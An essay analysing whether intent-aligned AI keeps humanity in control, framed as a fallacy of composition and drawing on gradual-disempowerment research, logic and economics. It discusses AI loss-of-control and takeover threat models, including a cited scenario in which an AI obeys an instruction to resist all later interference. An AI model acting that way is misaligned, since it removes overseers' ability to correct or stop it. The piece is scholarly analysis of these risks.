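# The fallacy of composition in arguments that aligned AI keeps humanity in control

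## The step from obedient AI systems to human control

Many people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) believe that humans will stay in control of the future if engineers learn to build AI systems that do what the people they serve want, and if every powerful system serves somebody. Critics call this a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that a whole has a property because its parts have it. The dispute sharpened in 2025, when six researchers described *gradual disempowerment*, a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without an AI takeover. They argued that it could happen even if each AI system followed its designers' intentions. Other researchers replied that such obedient systems would prevent the worst outcomes once everyone could get them cheaply.

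### Agents, principals and intent alignment

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It might search a company's files, write and run code, place an order, read the reply and choose what to do next. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. Economists and lawyers also use "agent" and "principal" for a lawyer and a client, or a manager and shareholders, and they study what goes wrong when the agent serves itself at the principal's expense.

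Alignment research deals with the corresponding problem in machines. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, proposed a definition of *intent alignment*: an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. "Aligned" on its own is short for this. The definition covers what the system is trying to do, not whether it succeeds, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand a request or fail at a task. It also refers only to the principal's wishes, so software that helps a landlord find the highest rent the market will bear is aligned with the landlord even if the tenants object.

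A related idea is *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, proposed in 2014. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a corrigible AI as one that reliably cooperates with its programmers, even as it grows more capable and even while its goals are still flawed. If asked to maximise a company's profits, such a system would first ask over what period and within what limits, offer to flag costs that fall on outsiders, and make sure that the managers could change or cancel the order at any time. The managers would still decide what to do about the outsiders. MIRI's researchers think corrigibility is especially hard to train into a capable system. The argument about composition assumes that engineers have succeeded in doing so and concerns what follows.

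Most alignment research has studied one system serving one person. This is the simplest case, and a system that ignores its only user is unlikely to serve a whole society well. The usual training method also judges answers one request at a time. Human raters compare pairs of answers to a request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant until it scores well on those predictions. No step measures what happens when thousands of copies act at once for people with conflicting aims.

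### The argument in premises

Written out, the reasoning has three lines:

1. Every capable AI system has a human principal.
2. Each of these systems does what its principal wants.
3. Therefore, humans control what happens.

The premises are about pairs of one system and one principal, but the conclusion is about humans and the course of events in general. The premises don't cover how the actions of many systems combine, or how those actions affect people who instructed none of the systems. The conclusion follows once the argument includes a *bridging premise*, the claim that if each system does what its principal wants, then the principals together control the combined result. Without it, someone can accept both premises and consistently deny the conclusion. The *composition inference* is the step from "each AI obeys its principal" to "humans together control outcomes" without the bridging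 premise.

A participant in an online debate about gradual disempowerment illustrated the gap with a small model. Two rival teams, A and B, each pair some humans with an AI, and after a week only the stronger team survives. Team A's people tell their AI to gain as much power as it can for the team. Team B's people do the same but add that they must stay in control. The participant predicted that A would win, but that its people would have lost control of it by then. Both AIs would have done what their principals asked. This result depends heavily on the rule that only one team survives, and another participant asked why both could not. If both can, B's caution would lose it some ground but perhaps nothing more. The truth of the bridging premise therefore depends at least partly on how harsh the competition between principals is, which cannot be determined by studying a single system.

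### Who takes the step

Hardly anyone asserts the three lines bare. The people who come closest usually add something, and what they add does most of the work.

The simplest version comes from the same online debate, where one commenter called gradual disempowerment "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve", because a corrigible AI amounts to an extension of its user. The commenter compared using one to gaining prosthetic legs, and relying on an independent AI to being carried in a chair by bearers, but granted that corrigibility is still a concept and far from an engineering plan. The comparison describes one user and one machine well, but it doesn't cover what happens when everyone has a corrigible AI. If those users are competing with each other, better AI may only speed up the competition.

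Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued more carefully that if developers can align an AI with an individual at little extra cost, ordinary self-interest will keep power in human hands. In his account, shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their power, and with aligned AIs representing them and warning them of trouble, they will not vote it away. They do not need to cooperate for this to work. Self-interest is the premise that connects the alignment of individual AIs to human control. Greenblatt also assumes that people can protect themselves physically against weapons such as engineered pathogens.

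He expects only that *some* humans will hold most of the power, which is a narrower claim than "humans control what happens". He allows that the distribution may be extremely unequal, and worries about small groups using AI to seize control. He also said that the argument is not airtight, because in principle everyone's pursuit of power could do so much damage to everyone else that nobody ends up with much, though he saw no plausible story in which this happens. He doesn't think alignment settles the matter either. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he proposed remedies for the danger that most people lose their influence once their labour has no value, though he doubted that this would lead to deaths on a huge scale.

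Meta has come closest among AI companies to making this inference in public. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a short statement titled *Personal Superintelligence*, which promises everyone a personal AI that is more capable than any human and that they could direct towards their own goals. The statement is mainly about what individuals would gain. Zuckerberg moves only briefly from there to society, writing that a free society requires the company to aim to empower people as much as possible.

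A much longer essay of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, spells the step out. Zuckerberg argues that people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them. So if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will by then have solved alignment with individuals' interests, and this "should be sufficient to establish the necessary balance of power". Read alone, the sentence is close to a pure composition inference. The rest of the essay surrounds it with conditions:

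- Access is wide, with free versions for billions of people.
- No single, centralised superintelligence exists, and ideally several leading laboratories build models with different values.
- People direct the large majority of the world's machine intelligence.
- Those who defend against crime and attack have more computing power than the attackers.

The bridging premise in this case is a theory of checks and balances. Agents with competing principals restrain one another, as firms do in a market, and the restraint keeps outcomes acceptable to people. Zuckerberg supports it with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. The example is persuasive largely because it takes place in a court, where a judge applies rules that neither lawyer wrote and the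 loser has to comply. Without a judge, two parties with brilliant advocates might settle sensibly or might fight harder. The example therefore supports the claim that obedient agents add up to a good result inside an institution that already works, but the essay's argument depends on a broader claim.

Zuckerberg gives up the premise that every capable AI has a human principal when he discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. He writes that such an AI is by definition advancing its own goals, and that a laboratory that denies it a substantial share of computing power will fall behind. He proposes that Meta, the other leading laboratories and the cloud companies must collectively build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing most of it to people's goals. This would require fierce rivals to coordinate,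 and aligning each personal agent with its user does not by itself produce that coordination.

### The opposing thesis

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue the contrary view, that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system pursues its own local goal as intended. For example, a firm's system could cut costs, a ministry's system could raise revenue and a media company's system could hold viewers' attention, each to its principal's satisfaction, while people as a whole lose control of all three institutions. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone or seizing anything.

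Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues outline their argument in six claims. Large societal systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape regulation in their favour. If this went far enough, humans would permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

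The last of these claims met the most resistance. Several readers expected power to concentrate in a few people, such as big shareholders or rulers, but saw no reason why humans should lose it altogether. One of them asked for a single concrete story, plausible at every step, in which AIs end up running things according to values that no human endorses. That objection mostly doesn't affect the earlier claims, because if a few dozen people ran the world with obedient machines, most of humanity would still have lost control, even though every capable AI might have a human principal.

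In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit addresses the proposal that every person should have an aligned AI of their own. He points out that corporations and states pursue goals too. As an illustration, he supposes that humans now account for 60% of the world's goal-directed agency and corporations and states for 20% each. If each person then gets a personal AI, anyone who assumes that corporations and states won't get AIs too has to explain why, given that they are paying for the technology. Their AIs would probably be stronger, because better performance costs money. Kulveit imagines a minimum level for every citizen and far more for whoever can pay. Meta's plan looks similar, with a free version for everyone and an auction for people who want extra computing power.

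Kulveit thinks this would be worse than the present balance, in which a large company can already hire better lawyers than its customers can. Today a corporation relies on human thinking, so an individual who opposes it faces, at most, the best human it employs. Machine cognition removes that limit. A corporation's AIs can also share information and plans freely, while personal AIs, each loyal to a different user, may find it hard to act together.

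He says personal AIs would help at the margin, but thinks something like a state committed to empowering its citizens is also necessary. He acknowledges that the decisive step in his argument is conjecture, because there is no good theory of what happens when agents of unequal cognitive power bargain with one another. His research group in Prague began experiments on the question, then cut them back almost to nothing for lack of funds.

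David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, wrote that personal AI representatives will not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour, even if they are fully aligned. In a collective action problem, everybody would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by holding back. Duvenaud was not certain of his claim, which he thought depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. He gave the example of neighbouring states in an arms race. Their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might find cleverer ways of committing their own side in advance and make a settlement impossible.

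### Earlier statements of the worry

The idea that AI could do harm without any system failing its user predates the 2025 debate. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticized policy discussions for sorting dangers into accidents, where a system misbehaves, and misuse, where a person does. They added a third kind, *structural risk*, in which a technology changes the situation that people act in. In one of their examples, AI surveillance makes it much easier to locate an adversary's nuclear weapons, and the adversary might then fear a disarming first strike. A crisis could become more dangerous even though every system worked properly and nobody misused one.

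Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from the same year, also describes a gradual process, in which societies become very good at achieving what they can measure and slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they care about. However, the AI systems in his story pursue measurable stand-ins for what their principals want, so they are not fully aligned. The story is about obedience going subtly wrong, and it doesn't address what happens when AI systems really do obey.

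Andrew Critch and David Krueger took up that question in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They sorted problems of delegating work to AI by the number of people and systems involved: one person with one system, one person with several, several people sharing one, and several people with several systems. They wrote that the field had focused mostly on the case of one person and one system, and that success there would not automatically carry over to the others. The social conditions they considered hazardous included unsafe races to develop AI, the economic displacement of humans, and human enfeeblement, in which people lose skills because machines do the work instead. Krueger later co-authored *Gradual Disempowerment*.

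In 2021 Critch went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which describes humans losing control of an economy of automated companies, although no single system tries to take over. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, disputed his diagnosis. They argued that if people end up with a terrible outcome they could have avoided, their AIs cannot have been aligned, because aligned AIs would have helped them avoid it. When Greenblatt first objected to the 2025 paper, he pointed readers to those two replies.

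## When a property of the parts belongs to the whole

Reasoning from parts to a whole is sometimes correct. If every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden. Arguments that aligned AI keeps humanity in control commit the fallacy of composition only if control differs from woodenness in some relevant way, and logicians have proposed a test for telling such properties apart.

### Two errors with one name

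The name goes back to Aristotle, whose *On Sophistical Refutations* lists the tricks by which a debater can seem to refute an opponent without doing so. One of the six that depend on language is *combination*, in which the debater runs together words that the speaker meant separately. "A man can walk while sitting" is true if it means that someone who is sitting has the power to get up and walk, but false if it means that he can do both at once. Aristotle thought the way to answer this trick was to separate the words again.

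Later logicians used the name for more than one error, and Maurice Finocchiaro, a philosopher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, complains that they often confuse them. One error is to switch between two senses of a plural phrase. A statement about a group can be read as being about each member separately (the *distributive reading*) or about the members together (the *collective reading*). In *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms* (2013), Finocchiaro quotes a textbook example, which argues that because a bus uses more petrol than a car, buses use more petrol than cars. Suppose a town has 100 buses that each burn 80 litres a day and 10,000 cars that each burn 4. A bus burns twenty times as much as a car, but together the buses burn 8,000 litres and the cars 40,000.

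"Humans control their AI systems" allows the same shift. It can mean that each person controls the system working for them (the distributive reading) or that people together control what all the systems do (the collective reading). An author can establish the distributive claim in one paragraph and rely on the collective one in the next without changing the wording. Inserting "each" or "together" exposes the switch, much as Aristotle advised.

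The other error, crediting a whole with a property of its parts, does not depend on ambiguous words. Someone who writes "each AI system obeys its principal, so the principals together control outcomes" has made the move from individuals to the group explicit and may still be wrong. In *Duets, Cartoons, and Tragedies*, Trudy Govier, a philosopher at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, considered whether the fallacy could be explained entirely as a shift of meaning. She concluded that it could not, because even after someone has spelled out what a word means for a group, they still need to say what evidence about individuals would support applying it.

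### A test for transfer

The best-known test comes from two articles by argumentation theorists in Amsterdam. In *The fallacies of composition and division* (1999), Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst asked when an argument can safely rely on the unstated premise that what applies to the parts applies to the whole. Their answer, which van Eemeren and Bart Garssen restated in *The fallacies of composition and division revisited* (2009), is that the property has to meet two conditions.

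It must be *absolute*, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing with others or with a standard for its type. "Red" is absolute in this sense, while "big" is relative, since a big mouse is a small animal. The property must also be independent of *structure*, the way the parts fit together. A heap of green peas is green however anyone piles it, but edible ingredients make an edible meal only if the cook combines them properly. That gives four combinations:

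| | Does not depend on arrangement | Depends on arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | wooden, red, iron: transfers | triangular, edible, poisonous: does not transfer |
| **Relative** | light, heavy, small: does not transfer | good, strong, poor: does not transfer |

Whether a whole shares a property of its parts can depend on the exact wording. If every part of a machine has weight, so does the machine, and Finocchiaro gives this as a case where the argument is valid even as a strict deduction. The argument fails if "has weight" is replaced with "is light". A combine harvester built entirely from aluminium has light parts, because aluminium is lighter than iron, but the machine is still heavy to move. The argument also fails for "cheap", since the Dutch designer Gerrit Rietveld's chairs use fairly cheap materials but are expensive.

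If every part of an object is made of rubber, the whole object is made of rubber. Safety doesn't carry over in the same way, because a combination of safe things may be dangerous. Two medicines may each be safe at the normal dose and dangerous for a patient who takes both. Conversely, sodium and chlorine are each poisonous, but together they make table salt. In both cases, the effect of the combination depends on how the components interact, so testing them one at a time won't reveal it.

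"Under human control" looks relative. A driver controls a car if it turns and stops when she wants, whereas people who say that a government has the economy under control are applying a much looser standard. A yes-or-no version, such as "some human can switch it off", avoids this problem, but whether the whole has that property depends on how its parts are arranged. Suppose that a thousand firms trade shares with software, and that a manager in each firm can switch off the firm's own program. Nobody can switch off the market, and a manager who acted alone would lose business without stopping it. Now suppose that the firms trade through an exchange whose director can halt all dealing. The programs and managers are the same, but now a human can switch off the market. At least on this version, control depends on arrangement, so it belongs with "edible" and not with "wooden".

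Even a property that meets both conditions may not transfer from the parts to the whole. In *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014), Finocchiaro points out that the conditions are at best necessary, not sufficient. For example, "contains an odd number of peas" involves no comparison and does not depend on arrangement, yet combining two bags that each hold an odd number of peas gives an even number. The test can therefore show that an inference from parts to whole needs more support, but not that the inference is valid.

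### The paradox of thrift

The standard case comes from economists, who associate it with John Maynard Keynes. If individuals try to save more during a depression, the community's total savings may fall. Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* included this in 1955 among several statements that sound paradoxical but are true.

In a hypothetical town, each household earns 100 a week, spends 90 and saves 10. All of this income comes from spending in the town, with an average of 90 from other households and 10 from firms buying equipment. One household then cuts its spending to 80 to save a fifth of its income instead of a tenth. The lost 10 is spread thinly across everyone else, so the household's own income stays very close to 100 and its savings double to 20.

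Now every household does the same. Each spends 80, firms still spend 10 per household, and so each household earns 90 the next week. It saves a fifth of that, spends 72, and earns 82 the week after, then 75.6. Income keeps falling toward 50, where each household spends 40 and firms spend 10. Each household then saves 10, as much as it did before they all tried to save more. If firms respond to poor sales by cutting their purchases to 8 per household, income falls further, to 40, and each household saves only 8.

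Every household kept to its plan and fully controlled its own budget, but none controlled its income, which depended on what the others spent.

The outcome also depends on the firms. If they had borrowed the extra savings and raised their purchases from 10 to 20, income would have stayed at 100 and every household would have saved 20, as it hoped. The truth of the bridging premise "If each household saves more, the town saves more" therefore depends on whether someone borrows the money and spends it. The premise is reasonable when business is good and much less so in a depression, when firms with unsold goods have little reason to expand.

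### Govier's bridges

Govier holds that the fallacy is real and important. In her simplest example, someone expects a duet by John and Susan to be superb because each sings so well alone. It may be, but the argument ignores whether they can sing together. Govier thinks the mistake is to overlook the relationships and interactions that individuals have in a group but not when considered one by one. She extends this even to arguments whose conclusions are true. If all the visible parts of a biscuit are brown, the biscuit is brown, but she thinks that someone who relied only on a general rule from parts to wholes reached that conclusion by luck. Van Eemeren and Garssen would say that colour transfers from the parts to the whole. The disagreement is small, because a reasoner who says this has supplied the premise that Govier finds missing.

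More examples of parts with a property do not show that the whole has it. Many early defenders of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined abuses under apartheid, moved from stories of individual forgiveness to claims of national reconciliation between black and white South Africans. Govier argues that more stories would not have been enough, because reconciliation between groups requires something to happen in the groups themselves. Similarly, if a laboratory tests ten thousand AI systems and finds that each obeys its user, the results support the premise that the systems obey but not the inference that humanity stays in control.

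She is mainly interested in when it makes sense to credit a group with a belief, an attitude or a decision, and she thinks it can make sense for organised groups. If a committee debates the national post, hears about delays and lost letters, and votes to stop using it, the committee distrusts the post. Its decision came out of a discussion and may differ from what any member would have decided alone. If the committee has authority to act for a larger association, and the association's members hear about the decision and don't object, the association distrusts the post too.

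It is harder to tell which attitudes belong to a crowd. Govier imagines 200,000 people in Paris protesting against a proposed law, about a hundred of whom start smashing windows. The crowd clearly opposes the law. But nobody speaks for the crowd, and she thinks one can't say whether it approves of the violence unless most people cheer or try to stop it.

Govier was not writing about AI, but her account suggests asking whether the people instructing AI systems can make decisions together. Citizens with a working parliament, or shareholders with an attentive board, can settle on something together and have obedient systems carry it out. Several billion people giving separate instructions are more like a crowd. Their instructions will have a combined result, but on Govier's account humanity would not have decided on it. Whether humanity could still be said to control that result depends on what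 control means.

### How often real arguments commit it

Finocchiaro admires Govier's analysis but thinks it undermines her conclusion. If some arguments from individuals to groups succeed, reasoning from parts to wholes cannot always be a fallacy. He therefore calls any argument from parts to a whole an *argument of composition*, and only those that go wrong fallacies of composition. He also doubts that these fallacies form a single kind. Govier had observed that the same gap can occur in a deduction, an analogy, a generalisation from cases or an inference to the best explanation. In his view, the fallacies all oversimplify how the small scale relates to the large one, but people oversimplify in many ways.

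Logicians disagree about how common the fallacy is. Richard Whately, an English logician, wrote in 1826 that no fallacy was more common. The philosopher Howard Kahane reported in a 1973 textbook that non-trivial real-life examples were unusual. Economists tend to side with Whately, and Finocchiaro found that economists on both the left and the right warned against the error.

He looked for serious cases outside economics and found three historically important ones. In one, the Scottish philosopher David Hume criticised the inference that the whole universe had a designer, as machines do, because parts of nature resemble machines. Hume asked whether watching a hair grow could teach anyone how a man comes into being. In another, Galileo attacked Aristotle's argument that the whole earth moves naturally towards the centre because pieces of it do.

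The remaining case, from political science, bears most directly on AI. In 1911 Robert Michels argued that even political parties with democratic aims end up in the hands of a few leaders, and that a democratic society must go the same way. Seymour Martin Lipset, an American sociologist, replied that a society can be democratic even if its organisations are not, as long as its institutions prevent any one group from dominating the others. The way parts are arranged can thus give the whole a property they lack, as well as remove one they have. Zuckerberg's argument that agents with competing principals will restrain one another resembles Lipset's reply.

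Finocchiaro was unsure whether such cases are common, or even whether all three arguments are mistaken, since someone might answer the critics. He proposed studying the fallacy by starting from accusations that someone has committed it and treating each accusation as an argument that could itself fail. The textbook definition that Samuelson adopted covers only someone who attributes a property of the part to the whole "on that account alone". By that standard, very few people who expect aligned AI to keep humans in control commit the fallacy. Greenblatt relies on self-interest as well as obedience, and Zuckerberg relies on wide access and rival laboratories. A critic has to show that these additional premises are false or too weak, rather than just name the fallacy.

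### A deduction or a matter of likelihood

The three-line argument is deductively invalid because there is at least one possible case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. In the market without an exchange, every trading program does what its manager wants, but the managers have no way to decide what the market does.

Finocchiaro points out, though, that people usually offer arguments of composition to show that a conclusion is likely, without claiming to prove it. Read that way, the argument about AI has an unstated premise, something like "when machines do what their owners want, people generally remain in charge". Past experience partly supports this. Looms and lorries did what their owners wanted, and people still ran the factories and the roads. But those machines needed people to work them, and the firms and governments that owned them needed workers and taxpayers.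 Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence. If they are right, past machines are a poor guide, just as thirty prosperous years of household saving would be a poor guide to what happens when everyone saves in a slump.

The premises still give the conclusion some support on this reading. A powerful AI system that ignores its principal directly threatens human control, so learning that every system obeys should make anyone more confident that humans will keep control. How much more confident depends on how likely people are to lose control in other ways, for example through competition between firms that all have obedient systems, and that likelihood can't be estimated from the systems' obedience.

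Both readings need the bridging premise, so they differ less than they seem to. If the systems obey, the conclusion is about as likely as that premise.

### Reasoning backwards from a loss of control

The reverse error is the *fallacy of division*, which attributes a property of the whole to its parts. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the example of an irresolute cabinet, whose ministers aren't necessarily irresolute, since each may know exactly what they want and want something different. *Composition and Division*, an entry in a reference work from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, describes teetotallers who reason that because drinking a lot makes people ill, a single drink does too. Drinkers reason in the opposite direction, that because one drink is healthy, several are too.

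With AI, the corresponding mistake is to reason that if humanity has lost control, some AI system must have disobeyed. The cause may instead be how the systems' work combined, as with the ministers. Officials who made this mistake would look for a faulty model, and if every model passed its tests, they might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

This backward inference, "if humans have lost control, some system disobeyed", is logically equivalent to the composition inference, "if every system obeys, humans stay in control", so anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. Christiano and Kosoy's reply to Critch takes the backward form, but it doesn't commit the fallacy of division, because they support the step by pointing to the help that aligned AIs would have provided. Logic alone can't settle whether that reason is good, because the answer depends on what such systems could foresee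 and what their principals could do about it.

Critics of the composition inference can commit the *argument from fallacy*, which is to conclude that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. Aristotle noted that a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it does not prove it. For example, a householder reasons badly if she infers that saving more would work for her whole town because it worked for her, but in a good year her conclusion is true. Similarly, humans might keep control of a world full of obedient AI systems even if everyone who predicted this had relied only on the composition inference.

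Anyone who predicts that humans will lose control needs reasons beyond the fallacy itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers some in its claims about what happens to institutions that no longer need human labour. Even if those claims are wrong, the argument that aligned AI keeps humanity in control still needs a premise connecting the alignment of individual AI systems to humanity's overall control.

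## What "humanity stays in control" can mean

"Humanity stays in control" can mean at least four things, and the argument from obedient AI needs a different premise to connect obedience to each. Obedience comes much closer to guaranteeing some of them than others.

### Four readings

- *Own-AI control*: each person controls the AI that works for them. Each system has to do what its user wants, and would have to do something else if the user wanted something else.
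- *Individual say*: each person keeps some influence over the decisions that affect them. For every such decision, there must be something the person can do, such as voting, complaining or refusing to buy, that would make at least a small difference.
- *Human rule*: some human or other controls every important decision. Each decision needs at least one person who could have made it go another way. It may be a different person each time or the same person every time.
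- *Collective control*: people together control the overall course of events. They need a way to settle on a course, and the course has to change if they settle on something different.

If everyone has an intent-aligned AI, own-AI control follows almost directly, except where a system tries to do what its user wants and fails. The composition inference goes from own-AI control to collective control. Individual say and human rule lie between the two, and either can look sufficient. But own-AI control, individual say and human rule each fail to guarantee collective control.

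*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes Chicago traffic that sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. Cautious drivers have to go faster than they think is safe, because driving much more slowly than everyone else is also dangerous. Every driver controls their own car, and an obedient AI chauffeur in each one would change nothing if every passenger asked it to keep up with traffic. Voters have set a speed limit through their representatives, but the traffic doesn't follow it. The paper raises the concern that AI agents with a high tolerance for risk could put the same pressure on cautious people in markets.

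People can also each have some say without controlling the outcome together. Suppose a company runs a city's road toll, and its contract sets the toll at nine-tenths of the figure a formula recommends plus one-tenth of the average figure residents ask for. The formula recommends $10. If one of 100,000 residents changes her request from $10 to $0, the toll falls by a thousandth of a cent, so she has some say, as does every other resident. But if they all ask for $0, the toll is still $9, because the formula's figure has most of the weight.

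Two different failures are possible even when humans rule. In the first, fifty presidents each decide how many weapons their country buys, and their officials and machines obey them. A human controls every purchase, but without a treaty or a forum where the presidents can agree, nobody controls the arms race. In the second, a dictator decides everything and the rest of the population has no influence.

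Collective control doesn't guarantee control in the other senses either. An electorate could ban personal AI systems, and people would then control the course of events together without any of them having their own AI.

### A world run by thirty people

Suppose thirty people own all the advanced AI systems, along with the factories, farms and armies. The systems obey their owners perfectly. Nobody needs the labour of the other eight billion people, but the thirty feed and house them well. Every capable AI in this world has a human principal and does what that principal wants, so both premises of the argument are true.

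Human rule holds completely. Own-AI control also holds, though in an odd way, because everyone who has a capable AI controls it but nearly everyone has none. The thirty could make it hold for the whole population by giving everyone an obedient assistant that books holidays and drafts letters, without giving up anything important.

Almost no one has individual say. One of the rulers might read petitions and act on some of them, but the petitioners would have a little influence only while she kept reading them. Humanity also lacks collective control, because nothing would change if the other eight billion people all agreed on something that the thirty opposed.

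The thirty have collective control among themselves if they meet as a council and keep to its decisions. If they are rivals, each may have to build weapons because the others do, like the fifty presidents. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that a claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies who has control and at what level. Here the thirty individuals control their own estates, the thirty as a group may or may not control the world, and humanity does not. In this world, "humans control what happens" is true if it means human rule and false if it means collective control by humanity.

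### Control and getting what one wants

To judge whether a group has control, one asks whether the outcome would have been different if its members had settled on something else. The eight billion might be content, and perhaps they have lost nothing that matters, but that is a claim about their welfare, which depends on whether what happens is good for them.

Suppose a private company supplies one town with clean, cheap water but ignores every request from the residents. They are well served but have no control, because the company would carry on as before even if they voted to change how the water is treated. In the next town, the residents control the waterworks through an elected board, but they use that control badly. They choose to put off repairs to save money, the board does as they wish, and the pipes burst.

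Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. They exclude goals that would come about anyway because otherwise a person who set the goal that the sun rise tomorrow would count as controlling the sunrise. Reliability matters because a person who sets out to win the lottery and wins was lucky and did not control the outcome. The definition also covers setting goals, so a group can lose control by becoming unable to decide what it wants, even if it could have achieved whatever it decided on.

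Setting goals is the harder half of control for humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way to check its progress and correct its course. They nevertheless think it sometimes acts as one. Collective control requires people to find a problem, settle on a response and change the outcome, and people did this with the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that industrial chemicals were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the bans allowed the layer to begin recovering.

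Control can disappear without anyone acquiring it. If people submit so much AI-generated fake evidence that judges can no longer tell it from real evidence, the courts lose control of their work, even though no AI system runs them. Chin and colleagues take cases like this to show that AI far short of superintelligence can already cause people to lose some of their control.

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) gives a reason why the well-fed population might have a complaint. It distinguishes having power over people from disempowering them. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power to help them improve. Illegitimate power over people is *domination*. Some philosophers hold that domination exists as soon as someone has such power, even if they never use it. On that view, kind rulers who answer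 to nobody still dominate the people they feed.

People can also get what they want because something has changed what they want. Bales notes that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. A satisfaction survey would not detect this. Anyone assessing collective control would have to ask how people came to have their goals, as well as whether they achieved them.

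### The unanimity test

One participant in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment complained that people worry about losing control without saying what control is. The participant suggested an extreme definition, in which humanity is in control if any action that all humans chose would occur. If the definition requires only a majority to choose the action, the condition already fails to hold. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, they could not reliably force it to, because the law protects the company. Even a very large majority could not do so quickly.

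Another participant disagreed about large majorities, saying that Congress could probably pass a law if enough American voters cared strongly about something. The participant thought the exceptions would be majorities made up mostly of people without power, and that these cases showed unequal power among humans more than a loss of power by humans as a whole.

Unanimity is too weak a test of collective control. Any dictatorship would pass it, because "all humans" includes the most powerful ones. In the world of the thirty rulers, if everyone on earth chose to close a mine, the mine would close, because its owner would be among those choosing.

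A group of people is *decisive* if whatever it agrees on happens, even when everyone else objects. If a small group is decisive, so is any larger group that includes it, because the larger group can only agree on something if the small one does. All of humanity is therefore decisive whenever any group of humans is. In the thirty rulers' world, the thirty are decisive, at least if they act together, and the other 7,999,999,970 people are not. Under majority voting, any group of more than half the voters is decisive. The unanimity test can't distinguish these two worlds, because it only tests whether all of humanity is decisive, which is true in both.

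The test is also too weak because it assumes that people have already agreed. If every driver in Chicago chose to keep to the speed limit tonight, traffic would slow down. The drivers therefore pass the test, even though they have no practical way to make that choice together. Collective control also has to include a way to reach a decision together, such as a parliament, a treaty or an election.

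Read literally, though, the test is too strong. Everyone on earth might choose to stop an earthquake, but they would fail whether or not humanity was in control. Limiting the test to attainable goals, as Chin and colleagues do, removes this problem. The majority version is also too strong, because citizens often deliberately make it hard for a bare majority to act fast, by protecting property and individual rights in a constitution. If the same citizens can amend the constitution, they have imposed these limits on themselves and can remove them. A test that required a majority to get its way at once would imply that no constitutional democracy controls its own affairs.

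The unanimity test is still useful as a minimum standard. If everybody wanted to shut down some AI systems and could not, even though it was physically possible, then both human rule and collective control would have failed for that decision. Where that standard is met, it is more informative to ask how large a group must be to change the course of events, whether it matters who belongs to it, and how long the change takes.

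### What official and scholarly definitions cover

Most official definitions concern control over AI systems, but not control over the course of events. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control" and people have no clear way to regain it. The word "anyone" makes this a version of human rule, applied to systems instead of decisions, because a single person who could still stop the systems would be enough to avoid loss of control.

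The panel distinguished *active* loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from *passive* loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Passive loss of control is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the panel acknowledged that researchers had studied it very little.

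The panel also distinguished control from welfare. Losing control need not be catastrophic, as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. Catastrophes can also happen while humans remain in control, for example if criminals use AI to attack others.

One of the panel's scenarios shows how an AI's obedience can end human control. A person with a sufficiently capable system might instruct it to resist all interference and ignore any later requests. If the system obeyed, nobody could direct it afterwards.

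A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limited its section on loss of control to active scenarios. A footnote distinguishes passive scenarios and refers readers to a section on human autonomy. That section defines autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, and its evidence is about individuals. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using it. The report mentions that such losses might accumulate across economic, political and social systems, but calls this highly speculative and says that no method exists for measuring it. Neither section fully covers collective control.

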